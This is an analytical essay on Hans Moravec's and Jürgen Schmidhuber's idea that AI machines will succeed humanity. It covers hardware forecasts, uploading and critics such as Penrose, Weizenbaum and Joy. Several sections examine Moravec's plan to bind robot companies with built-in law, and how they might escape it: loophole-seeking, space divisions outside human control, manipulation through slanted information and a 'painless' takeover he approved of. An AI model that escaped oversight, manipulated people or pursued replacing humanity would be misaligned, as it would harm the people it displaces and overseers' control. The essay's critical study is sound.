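# Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the idea of machines as humanity's heirs

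## Moravec's case for machine descendants, up to "Mind Children" (1988)

Hans Moravec, born in 1948, is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he argued that intelligent machines will take over from humans, and that people should welcome them as offspring. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has long told interviewers that AIs will spread through space, where humans cannot follow. Both men are forerunners of what people now call successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life, even if humans die out.

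Discussions of this view often conflate three claims: a forecast that machines will replace us, a value judgement that this would be good, and advice not to resist. Someone can expect machines to replace us and hate the thought, or find a machine civilisation splendid and still hold that the people now alive are entitled to refuse it.

Moravec made all three claims ten years before *Mind Children*. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that humans will fail to keep up in the long run, and that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe." He posed the value judgement as a question. Everyone dies, and whatever outlasts us lies in our children and our culture, so "shouldn't we be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible?" He also argued against resistance, calling any hobbling of that culture's growth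 "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide."

### Forerunners, and a slow robot

The forecast that machines will succeed us predates the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper signed "Cellarius", Samuel Butler treated watches as the evolved descendants of clocks and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected the machines to keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and thought we would probably be better off for it. Yet he then demanded the immediate destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, but the letter shows that a writer can predict machine successors, and even describe them favourably, while urging people to prevent them.

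In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined linked brains living in cylinders, with synthetic parts gradually replacing their cells without interrupting consciousness. He gave this, or something like it, about an even chance. He thought unaltered humans might stay on Earth in a zoo so well run that they wouldn't notice they were in one. Bernal's heirs are altered people, whereas Moravec's are machines that people build from scratch, a difference that matters a good deal when the heirs are described as children.

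Moravec came to the subject through his frustration with weak computers. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera that a mainframe computer steered by radio. The Cart would move about a metre, then stop for ten minutes or more while the computer located the obstacles. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs in about five hours. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the laboratory's computer was far too weak for even simple stereo vision, while his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing machines were fast enough and that only theory was missing. Moravec set out to measure how much more powerful computers needed to be.

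### The forecast in numbers

He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and because robot-vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, according to Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book. Each fibre reports roughly ten times a second on its own patch of the image: a spot here, an edge or a movement there. A program needed at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such result. Multiply these together,

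1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second,

and the retina comes out level with the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

Moravec's next step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is less certain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. He took 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain. He then plotted the computing power that a dollar had bought since 1900 and found that the cost of a calculation fell a thousandfold every twenty years. Desktop machines were a million times too weak, so at that rate they would match the brain in forty years, around 2028. He expected a supercomputer to do so in a little over twenty years.

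Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the target. Scaling up by volume alone, he arrived at 100 trillion instructions a second, plus 100 trillion bytes of memory at one byte per synapse. His predicted date barely changed, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than before, and he expected home computers to reach the new target before 2030. He also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to the game.

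His earlier predictions were worse. In his 1978 essay, he predicted that human-equivalent hardware would arrive in ten years, for the price of a medium-large computer. In 2004 he remembered the ten-year figure, from a first write-up in 1974, as the likely result of an Apollo-scale effort costing billions, but the published version did not include that condition.

The lines cross at the date when a cheap machine does as many operations a second as Moravec credited to the brain. Readers often remember this as a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 or so, but Moravec forecast software separately. His rough dates were about 2000 for general-purpose robots, perhaps 2020 for robots with a built-in simulator of the world, and 2030 for robots that also used the reasoning programs of conventional AI. He had no curve to support those dates. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with the economist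 Robin Hanson, Moravec said that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as raw speed.

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec had predicted. Several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations a second by 2004, and Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card for video games, did so in 2017. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money), performs about 105 trillion, enough to meet the higher estimate of 1998. Graphics cards reach such speeds only on work that splits into thousands of similar streams, though retina-like processing does. The RTX 5090 also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

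AI itself took a different route from the one he recommended. He expected the fastest progress from robots that see and move, and he rated the neural networks of the 1980s as best at the sort of learning a slug can do. Neural networks trained mostly on text overtook everything else. He also doubted in 1998 that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when real people were so plentiful. Companies now devote far more expensive machines to AI, because one trained program can serve millions of users, and the strongest models do not fit on a single RTX 5090. (The same 1998 paper contains the germ of this: supercomputers at the factory would do the learning, and each robot would get a copy.)

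His predictions about which abilities machines would master first have held up better. He pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines are now very good at chess and theorem-proving. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described an OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of approximate computation. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on questions that people find easy and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, which had also held up the Cart. Conversation is the exception to Moravec's order, since machines mastered it well before physical work such as plumbing.

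### The genetic takeover

Fast hardware might let machines match people, but that alone would not show that machines would replace them. Moravec had two further arguments that they would.

The first argument, from 1978, is economic. Machines that think as well as people would cost less to make and maintain, could live in open space, and could redesign themselves. Communities with more machines per person would therefore grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. That could happen even if every human lived on in comfort, so Moravec's claim at this stage is about who does most of the thinking in the solar system.

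Moravec's second argument goes further. He presented it in September 1987 at the first conference on artificial life, in Los Alamos, and published it as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989). The phrase "genetic takeover" comes from A. Graham Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist who also spoke at the conference and who proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, organic molecules first helped the clay copy itself, then became able to copy themselves without it, and finally replaced it. Larry Yaeger's *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987) records Moravec's estimate that human-level machines were 20 to 50 years away, depending on whether one wanted them in a supercomputer or a Macintosh.

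Moravec applies the clay story to humans. Most organisms pass on information almost entirely through their genes. Humans also pass on culture through speech, books and now computers, and culture changes within years, while genes take many thousands. Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it, but Moravec argues that machines carry more of it each year and will one day be able to maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture can then pass from machine to machine without DNA. Moravec called the resulting world postbiological.

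Doubts about the clay theory do little harm to Moravec's argument, which needs only the principle of takeover. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* collects what other writers made of the theory. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry reject it because nobody has convincingly shown heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies sees very little experimental support for it but calls the principle of takeover sound.

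Even if machines could carry culture without us, it does not follow that they will push us out. Libraries have long held more than anyone can remember, and people still read. To show that machines will displace us, Moravec has to rely on his economic argument that societies that hold back lose to those that do not. That may well be right, but it depends on the political question of whether people can agree on limits and enforce them. His forecast is no longer safe if they can, and there is little need for his advice against resisting if they cannot.

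### From descendant to child

Moravec moves quickly from the claim that machines descend from our culture to the claim that they are our children. The second claim implies more than a shared origin, because people ordinarily want their children to flourish and will give up a lot for it, so it needs a separate premise.

If a people learned writing and mathematics from their neighbours and then wiped them out, the conquerors would descend in part from their victims' culture, but the victims would have no reason to be glad about it. Moravec is on firm ground in discounting shared genes, since adoptive parents and children can be family without them. Brad Leithauser (1989) titled his New Yorker review of the book *No Loyalty to DNA*, and it is fair to ask why anyone should feel such loyalty. But adoption brings years of care, and usually some affection in return. Whether machines and people would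 have such a relationship depends on how people build the machines and what the machines come to want, and descent alone settles neither. The takeover analogy is also awkward for Moravec, because nobody supposes that the clay benefited from being replaced.

Machine successors also differ from children because children outlive parents who were going to die anyway, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan. Moravec answers this with his remark about suicide. Sooner or later, he wrote, there will be a deadly virus, an asteroid, a nova or an invasion from the stars, and capable offspring will cope better than we would. This is a good reason to build capable machines. But it is a reason to accept replacement only if the "we" who would otherwise commit suicide already includes the machines, because human beings do not survive by being displaced.

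Moravec suggested that the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" take along everything we value, including the information in our minds and genes, so that it could reconstitute a human community if needed. If it did, the machines would be heirs in a much fuller sense, but he was guessing about what would benefit them. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a hostile essay on Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, points out that love and curiosity are human traits and that beings so unlike us might not want to revive anybody. It adds that our lemur-like ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, and that we are no better placed to judge the machines' world.

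The lemur can be turned around. Human lives can be good even though no lemur could have foreseen them, so strangeness by itself counts for little against the heirs. What a parent would want to know is whether the heirs have experiences at all, and whether they care about anything worth caring about. Moravec's own mechanism is discouraging on the second point, since it favours whichever communities expand fastest, whatever they happen to value. (His later writing adds generations of robots and laws to bind them, partly to deal with this.)

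### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec admitted that being upstaged by one's own offspring would disappoint anyone who had hoped to see the future in person. For them he proposed uploading, the transfer of a mind from brain to computer. The 1978 essay introduces it as an option "for the egomaniacs among us".

In the version Moravec gave in *After Life*, the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand packed with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The hand scans the top layer of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates it. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with the tissue's and adjust the program until the two nearly match. The patient then tests the program with a button. While the patient holds it down, the program's output overrides the tissue's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes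 the cells and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the abandoned body dies, and the person wakes in a new one.

The procedure illustrates Moravec's view of what a person is. In a passage of *Mind Children* quoted by The New Atlantis, he identifies himself with the pattern and process going on in his head and body, and dismisses the material underneath as "jelly". If preserving the pattern preserves the person, a gradual operation is not strictly necessary, and Moravec says that quicker transfers or backup tapes would also work. The layer-by-layer surgery is there to persuade readers by letting them imagine an unbroken stream of thought, which switching on a separate copy does not offer.

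Uploading raises a familiar problem about copies. If the pattern runs on two machines, both have an equal claim to be the patient, yet they go on to lead different lives. Moravec accepts this cheerfully. His account of life after uploading raises a deeper problem. The uploaded person thinks a thousand times faster, edits out boredom, and swaps memories with others, until most of what they remember happened to somebody else. Moravec writes that concepts of life, death and identity will "lose their present meaning". But if a person *is* a pattern, someone whose pattern has been so thoroughly rewritten has not survived. By his own test, uploading prolongs a person's life for a while, and the mind that eventually replaces them is another kind of descendant.

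The hardware forecast doesn't put a date on any of this either. The 1998 estimate works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. The estimate assumes efficient programs that do the same job as a thousand neurons together. A surgeon trying to match living tissue signal by signal might need far more computing power.

### Penrose and Hayles

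The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and found the operation horrific. His most interesting objection to the button is that the patient may not notice what is being lost. Someone who loses a small part of the cortex may be unaware of it, and as the surgery continues, less of the patient remains to notice anything. Awareness could therefore fade without the patient realizing, whatever the computer went on to do.

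The best reply came later, from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). If each replacement part sends exactly the signals that the old part would have sent, the patient will go on believing and reporting that colours are as bright as ever. If the patient's experience were fading anyway, a perfectly rational person would be wrong about nearly everything they felt. Chalmers thinks this is logically possible but very implausible. His reply is strong if the parts are perfect substitutes, but a patient with an inferior implant is still in the position Penrose described.

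Penrose denies that a computer could be a perfect substitute. He argues that conscious thought uses physical processes which no computer can simulate, and he defends this with Gödel's theorem. The theorem says, roughly, that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, Penrose argues, so they are not running such a system. In *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Moravec (1995) answered with a comic dialogue in which a robot offers the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that the sentence is true, but Penrose cannot consistently believe it. Nobody would conclude from this that robots understand something Penrose cannot, and Moravec's point is that Penrose's argument is no better. Penrose also predicted in his review that, if his view was right, computers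 would never achieve genuine insight, however fast they became. That is very hard to maintain now that machines settle problems on which mathematicians had been stuck for decades, at least if insight is judged by results.

Penrose also complained that Moravec ignored the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a program might reproduce everything a brain does and still feel nothing. If Searle is right, machines could outdo us at everything and inherit the Earth, leaving nobody on it who is aware of anything. Moravec would have predicted the outcome correctly, but his approval of it would be badly wrong. He replied in the 1998 paper that the evidence for a mind lies in performance, and that once machines can converse as intelligently as any human on any subject, it will be self-evident that they have minds. Machines now converse very well, but it is not self-evident that they have minds.

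The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's operation, which struck her as a nightmare. She wondered how anyone could suppose that a mind would stay the same in a different medium, as though it had no connection with the body. She traced the idea to researchers in cybernetics and communication theory who, after the Second World War, came to define information as a pattern independent of whatever carries it. In her account, this was a useful simplification for engineers that others later mistook for a discovery about people. Hayles asked a similar question about researchers who called their computer programs alive, namely which unspoken assumptions and stories about the programs made that easy to say.

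A defender of Moravec can answer that the history of an idea does not show it to be false, that the operation ends with the patient in a new body, and that the program could include hormones and gut feelings if these turn out to matter. Moravec agreed with Hayles that the mind would not stay the same, since he expected the new abilities to change the personality. They disagree about whether the changed person is still the patient. The New Atlantis criticizes Moravec's view by comparing the difference between the patient before and after to the difference between a baby and the adult it becomes, but people survive growing up.

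## Moravec's plan for a peaceful handover and the objections to it (1989–2000)

Moravec proposed uploading for individuals who wanted to keep pace with the machines. During the 1990s he worked out a plan for everybody else, which he presented in a long article, *The Age of Robots* (1993), and then in *Robot* (1999). In *Robot* he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and pass it by 2050. People would live comfortably, perhaps for a long while, on the earnings of machines that had to obey human law. Moravec himself thought this arrangement would probably break down eventually.

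### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds in about forty years. His 1993 timetable ran as follows.

| Generation | Years | Instructions a second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1 billion | Reptile | Sees, moves and handles objects well enough for general work |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30 billion | Mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures |
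| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | Primate | Simulates the world and rehearses in the simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 trillion | Human | Reasons about what it simulates |

If the kitchen counter is too cramped for its task, a first-generation robot is stuck until somebody changes the counter or the program. A second-generation robot finds a way to do the task by trial and error. A third-generation robot practises in simulation before acting, and can copy a person it has watched. If someone tells a fourth-generation robot that the bath is running, it adds the water to its model of the house, predicts the flood and goes to turn off the tap.

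The fourth-generation figure is less than a third of the same article's figure for a human brain. The early dates also soon slipped, and in *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec moved the reptile stage to about 2020. The questioner in *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, like fusion power. "Patience," Moravec replied, adding that fusion now seemed only ten years off. The rest of his plan depends less on the dates than on eventually having a machine that can do any job.

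### Retirement from birth

Moravec expected that once such machines existed, almost everyone would lose their place in farming and manufacturing and make a living by amusing other people. But customers would run short of money. A hairdresser can buy food today because farm and factory workers pay for haircuts. Robots don't buy haircuts, so money spent on what they make would stay in their industries. At the absurd limit, Moravec wrote, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

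Shareholders would still collect dividends, but Moravec doubted that most voters would put up with a hereditary class of owners. James Albus, who headed automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, had proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec preferred to build on Social Security, the American state pension. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race." He told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that he had accepted redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", because there is little point in rewarding people for working harder when they cannot match the machines.

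But Moravec saw that a community which taxed companies too heavily would lose them, since poorer countries could attract them with lower rates. He thought this would teach people to keep their expectations modest, but it might also drive the tax towards zero. He told Blair that international rules could prevent the worst of this.

### Law built into the machines

The pensions would last only as long as the companies kept paying, so Moravec thought voters' main job in the twenty-first century would be to make sure they did. Robots would have no vote. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot, unlike a human slave, "can be constructed to enjoy the role". This seems inconsistent with his description of robots as humanity's children. He believed that these machines would have minds, and few people would admire parents who designed a child to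 enjoy serving them.

The control depends on dividing each company's mind into two parts. A powerful reasoning system makes plans and predicts their results, and much simpler modules score those results as good or bad. The scores determine the company's goals. Legislators would write the law into the scoring modules. Moravec imagined something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, expanded to cover perhaps all of company law, with weights to settle conflicts between rules.

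A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. It might still find "creative interpretations" of the law, so people would have to adjust the wording for a time. Other clauses would require lawful companies to act together against a rogue one, by force if necessary, and would require companies to split up if they grew too large.

Researchers now use the term alignment for this work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Moravec left the hardest part of it to the period of adjustment, when companies of superhuman intelligence would look for interpretations of the law and ordinary people would correct them. He also expected the companies to understand their customers well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", though these customers would also be the voters who write the law.

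People could endanger the plan too, since no built-in law would bind a human who had become a powerful machine. Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human, their pension and their vote, and leave Earth with enough money to set up a home in space.

### Where the protection ends

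Companies would also move into space, because Earth would tax large and dangerous plants heavily while competition for customers would demand ever bigger research projects. A company's space division would remain under the built-in law for as long as its parent survived. If the parent went bankrupt, the division would be on its own. It would seldom face situations the law covered, and the law would matter less and less as the division redesigned itself without human voters to direct the changes. Moravec called these companies "Exes", and used the same word for people who had given up being human.

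Moravec expected most Exes to behave decently, because beings who live indefinitely and can remember billions of others have good reason to guard their reputations. But a reputation for fair dealing is useful mainly with those who have something to trade, and it is unclear what retired humans could offer. He also wrote that an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably become their raw material, and that this might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late.

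Once the Exes had filled the space around them, they could grow only by making better use of the matter they already held. Limbs and lumps of rock would waste material that could be used for thinking. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec therefore predicted that competition would convert the whole inhabited part of the universe into computation. In *Robot* he called the spread of this region a "Mind Fire". A draft passage printed with Blair's interview describes it travelling as fast as any warning of its approach and memorizing whatever it consumes, so that life on Earth might continue as a simulation without noticing. Moravec used the physical limit on how much information a given space and mass can hold to calculate that the matter of one human body could store a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind.

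In October 1995 *Wired* published "Superhumanism", an interview with Moravec by the science-fiction writer Charles Platt. Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first set, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people made the machines, and that writing their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. (He later doubted that design could keep AI under control.) He described an orphaned space division as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Once such machines had outgrown those on Earth and begun to want the planet, he did not think humanity would last long. He believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

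Platt called this our demise. "But I don't consider it a demise," Moravec answered. He said the robots would continue us as children continue their parents, and would be more likely than biological children to resurrect us. They would be curious about their origins and could re-create human civilisation in simulation using few resources, compressing the data to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important". This reply depends on his view that a person is a pattern, and even someone who shares that view might ask who would decide which parts are redundant.

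Moravec's two remarks to Platt about resistance are hard to reconcile. He said that progress "is inflicted on people", just as evolution is, and that people like him were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. He also said that he only wanted to give people a choice, since they could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot and later whether to upgrade it. But people who never bought a robot would still be affected by everyone else's, and choosing whether to buy one would not give anyone a say in the takeover.

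### Weizenbaum's charge and Minsky's variant

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, came from a Jewish family and fled Nazi Germany in 1936. In February 1990 he lectured on *Mind Children* in Klagenfurt, Austria. His title, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* (1990), means "artificial intelligence as the final solution of the human question" and likens Moravec's programme to the Nazi genocide. Weizenbaum told the audience that his colleagues were calling, without regret, for humanity to disappear. He had read about 25 reviews of the book, and complained that the reviewers all asked whether the programme was feasible and missed what was wrong with it.

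He himself thought it was impossible, because much human understanding depends on having a body. He said that you need a shoulder to know what a hand on the shoulder can mean. But he feared the effect of the idea, because people who believe that humanity is going to disappear anyway may come to think a nuclear war less terrible.

Weizenbaum defended the comparison with the Nazis in a 1998 conversation, which Bernhard Pörksen published as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He said that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror every morning, but that he shared the Nazis' degraded picture of human beings and their fantasy of a perfect new man. Weizenbaum believed that describing people as nothing more than machines erodes respect for human life, as the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as vermin had done.

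As an accusation of murderous intent, this fails. Moravec proposed to pension people off, and his plan included elaborate measures to protect them. The comparison with vermin is loose as well, since the Nazis degraded one group to exalt another, whereas Moravec's description covered everybody, himself included. But he did expect machines to take the planet from whoever was living on it, and he approved of this in advance on their behalf. If superior minds kill people painlessly, they have still killed them. (Weizenbaum also traced the whole enterprise to men's envy of childbirth, which would not count against Moravec's argument even if it were true.)

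Weizenbaum had met this attitude before. He recalled an MIT seminar around 1970 whose participants, including Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, were asked where their loyalty would lie if human beings came into conflict with intelligence in the universe. By his account, he was the only person there who sided with the humans.

Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Scientific American, 1994) presented a sympathetic variant of Moravec's view. Minsky answered yes, but said the robots would be our children, and he preferred Moravec's phrase "mind children" to talk of "us" and "them". He focused on people replacing their failing parts, including the brain, with better artificial ones. If everyone did this, there would be no separate party to hand over to, and no need for laws to restrain it. Those who declined would be in the same position as Moravec's pensioners. Weizenbaum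 reports that Minsky said the robots would keep us as pets if we were lucky.

### Geraci on the religious pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued since 2006 that Moravec and Ray Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019) summarize the parallel in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. Both men divide the world into mind and software on one side and body and hardware on the other. They feel alienated by brains that learn slowly and bodies that die, and they look forward to a glorious new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds. The order of events also matches. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends, and in Moravec's plan a paradise of robot-made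 plenty precedes the end of biological life.

Moravec used religious language himself. In 1993 he wrote that the garden of earthly delights would be "reserved for the meek", and that those who wanted to eat from the tree of knowledge would have to leave. He had rejected his Catholic upbringing as a teenager, but he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways not so different from those of early theologians.

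Moravec's forecast could be right even though it resembles Revelation, and he could point to his cost curves and his economics to support it. But the resemblance is a good reason to ask whether each stage follows from the economics or merely fits the story. The comfortable retirement looks the most doubtful, because it depends only on the built-in law, unlike the thousand-year reign, which believers expect God to guarantee.

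### Joy, and whether the law would survive competition

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read *Robot* with alarm. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted a passage in which Moravec writes that biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, Moravec wrote, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to us without trying. Their industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Taxes and other government coercion, he added, give humans "some breathing room".

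Joy took the forecast seriously but thought the outcome would be terrible. He wrote that robots would "in no sense be our children". He had learned from a career spent trying to make software reliable that engineers overestimate their own designs, and a mistake in a machine that copies itself can spread quickly. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. Moravec had already told Platt that if people reversed the evolution of technology, most of us would starve. That may be true of the technology people already depend on, but nobody would starve for lack of the new technology Joy was asking them not to build.

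Moravec's safeguards have to restrain the same competition that, in his forecast, leads machines to replace us. They have some chance of working on Earth, where companies get their income from human customers. But those customers spend money that the companies have paid in tax, so the companies as a group give away whatever people consume. A company that could trade only with other machines, beyond the reach of the tax, would have more left to invest and would tend to outgrow the rest.

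Moravec's examples of willing servants have the same problem. He pointed to the worker castes of social insects and to self-sacrificing mothers as proof that nature can produce creatures content to serve. Natural selection preserves their devotion because they serve close relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A company gets no such genetic benefit from serving humans, so its loyalty will last only while courts and tax offices keep eliminating disloyal rivals. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* similarly argues that machines that upgrade their own designs would be subject to the same evolutionary laws as bacteria, so people should not expect a paradise in which robot servants meet every need.

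Lawful companies might still police the Earth successfully for a long time, since they would outnumber any single rogue and have no wish to join it. Space is the bigger problem, because Moravec wrote that the frontier, with fewer restrictions and more competition, would develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". He suggested widening the police clauses to include planetary defence, but then the slower side would have to hold off the faster one indefinitely. The Exes might not even need force. *The Senses Have No Future* describes robots that manipulate their neighbours by offering them useful information with subtle slants in it. Companies on Earth, always short of new products to sell, would be eager to accept such information.

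Moravec's 1978 argument against hobbling machines implies that the Earth of his retirement plan should lose to the frontier, because it taxes its machines, breaks up the largest and banishes anyone who wants to outgrow human limits. To preserve the plan, people would have to stop companies everywhere from ever escaping the law. If they could do that, they could also decide whether to build their successors at all.

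## Schmidhuber's forecast of AIs that leave for space

Moravec worried about machines that escape into space, because people could no longer make them obey the law. Jürgen Schmidhuber expects the most capable AIs to go there, and sees their departure as a reason for people on Earth to relax.

Schmidhuber, born in 1963, spent most of his career in Munich and Lugano and now works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network he developed with his student Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. It learns which parts of a long sequence, such as a spoken sentence, to remember. By 2017, according to his Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, Google's phones used it to recognize speech and Facebook used it for 4.5 billion translations a day. Another kind of network, the transformer, has since replaced LSTM for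 most of this work. His larger ambition dates from his boyhood, when he decided to build a machine that would learn to become much smarter than he was, so that he could retire.

### Artificial curiosity

Schmidhuber's idea of what advanced AIs will want comes from his research on curiosity. Since 1990 he has built learning systems out of two networks: a controller that chooses actions, and a world model that predicts what will happen next. In the first version, the controller was rewarded whenever the world model was wrong, which pushed it towards unfamiliar things. But random static on a screen is always unpredictable, so such a system could watch it forever. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, measured this improvement in bits. The agent keeps a record of everything it has seen, and its reward is the number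 of bits it saves when a better model compresses that same record.

Schmidhuber likes to illustrate this with a video of falling apples. Suppose the video takes up 1,000,000 bits when the agent stores every frame separately. Once the agent learns that all the apples speed up in the same way, it can predict most of each frame from the two before it. It then needs to store only the rule and the errors in its predictions, say 200,000 bits.

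reward = 1,000,000 − 200,000 = 800,000 bits

If the agent watches the video again and finds no better rule, it can't compress the video any further and gets no reward. It also gets no reward for watching static, which no rule can compress, or a dark room, which it can already predict perfectly. So it looks for things that it can't yet predict but can learn to. Schmidhuber thinks that babies, scientists and music lovers do the same, which would explain why people rarely want to hear a song ten times in a row.

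### From Earth to the galaxy

Schmidhuber predicts that AIs that choose their own goals will outdo those that people use as tools. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) said that AIs without this freedom will never become as smart as AIs that have it. This conjecture has little support so far, since the models that now settle famous mathematical problems learned mostly from human text and from tasks that people set.

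The free AIs then notice that nearly all matter and energy lies beyond Earth. Space is deadly to humans but suits robots, so they build factories there that build more factories. Once they have put receivers around other stars, they can send themselves by radio at the speed of light. Schmidhuber expects trillions of different kinds of AI, with partly conflicting goals, to compete and cooperate in ways people cannot foresee, with no single AI ruling the civilization.

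He has repeated this story for at least ten years, but the dates vary. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told a *Wired* event in 2016 that there would be trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt in 2050, and that AI would colonize the galaxy a few million years later. The date in the headline therefore fits the factories, not the colonization of the galaxy. In a 2017 Guardian interview quoted by Axios (2017), he said colonizing the galaxy would take a couple of million years. At a United Nations summit that June, he said it would take a few hundred thousand years, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017).

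Schmidhuber's newest statements focus on the first step. In a July 2026 podcast, which StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026) transcribes, he said the turning point will be a robot that can learn to operate all the machines people already have. Such robots could build more of their own kind and then improve the design. He calls the result a "civilization of machines", as quoted in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026).

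Schmidhuber admits that this step is proving slow. Computing has become about ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper in thirty, but he reckons robots have improved only about threefold in 25 years. This makes his date for the asteroid belt look doubtful. Going from one factory to a trillion takes forty doublings, or twenty years if the factories doubled every six months. The first one would therefore have to be running in space by 2030, and no robot can yet do the work of a plumber, Schmidhuber's favourite example.

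### Checking the larger figures

In a 2018 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than Earth. He is right. Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that it intercepts is

(6,371 ÷ (2 × 149,600,000))² ≈ 4.5 parts in 10 billion,

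or about one part in 2.2 billion. To collect the rest, though, the AIs would have to surround the Sun. A solar panel in the asteroid belt gets only about a seventh of the light that it would get near Earth, while one near Mercury gets almost seven times as much. In the 2026 podcast Schmidhuber named Mercury as a likelier starting point than the Moon, which makes better sense than the asteroid belt if energy is what the AIs are after.

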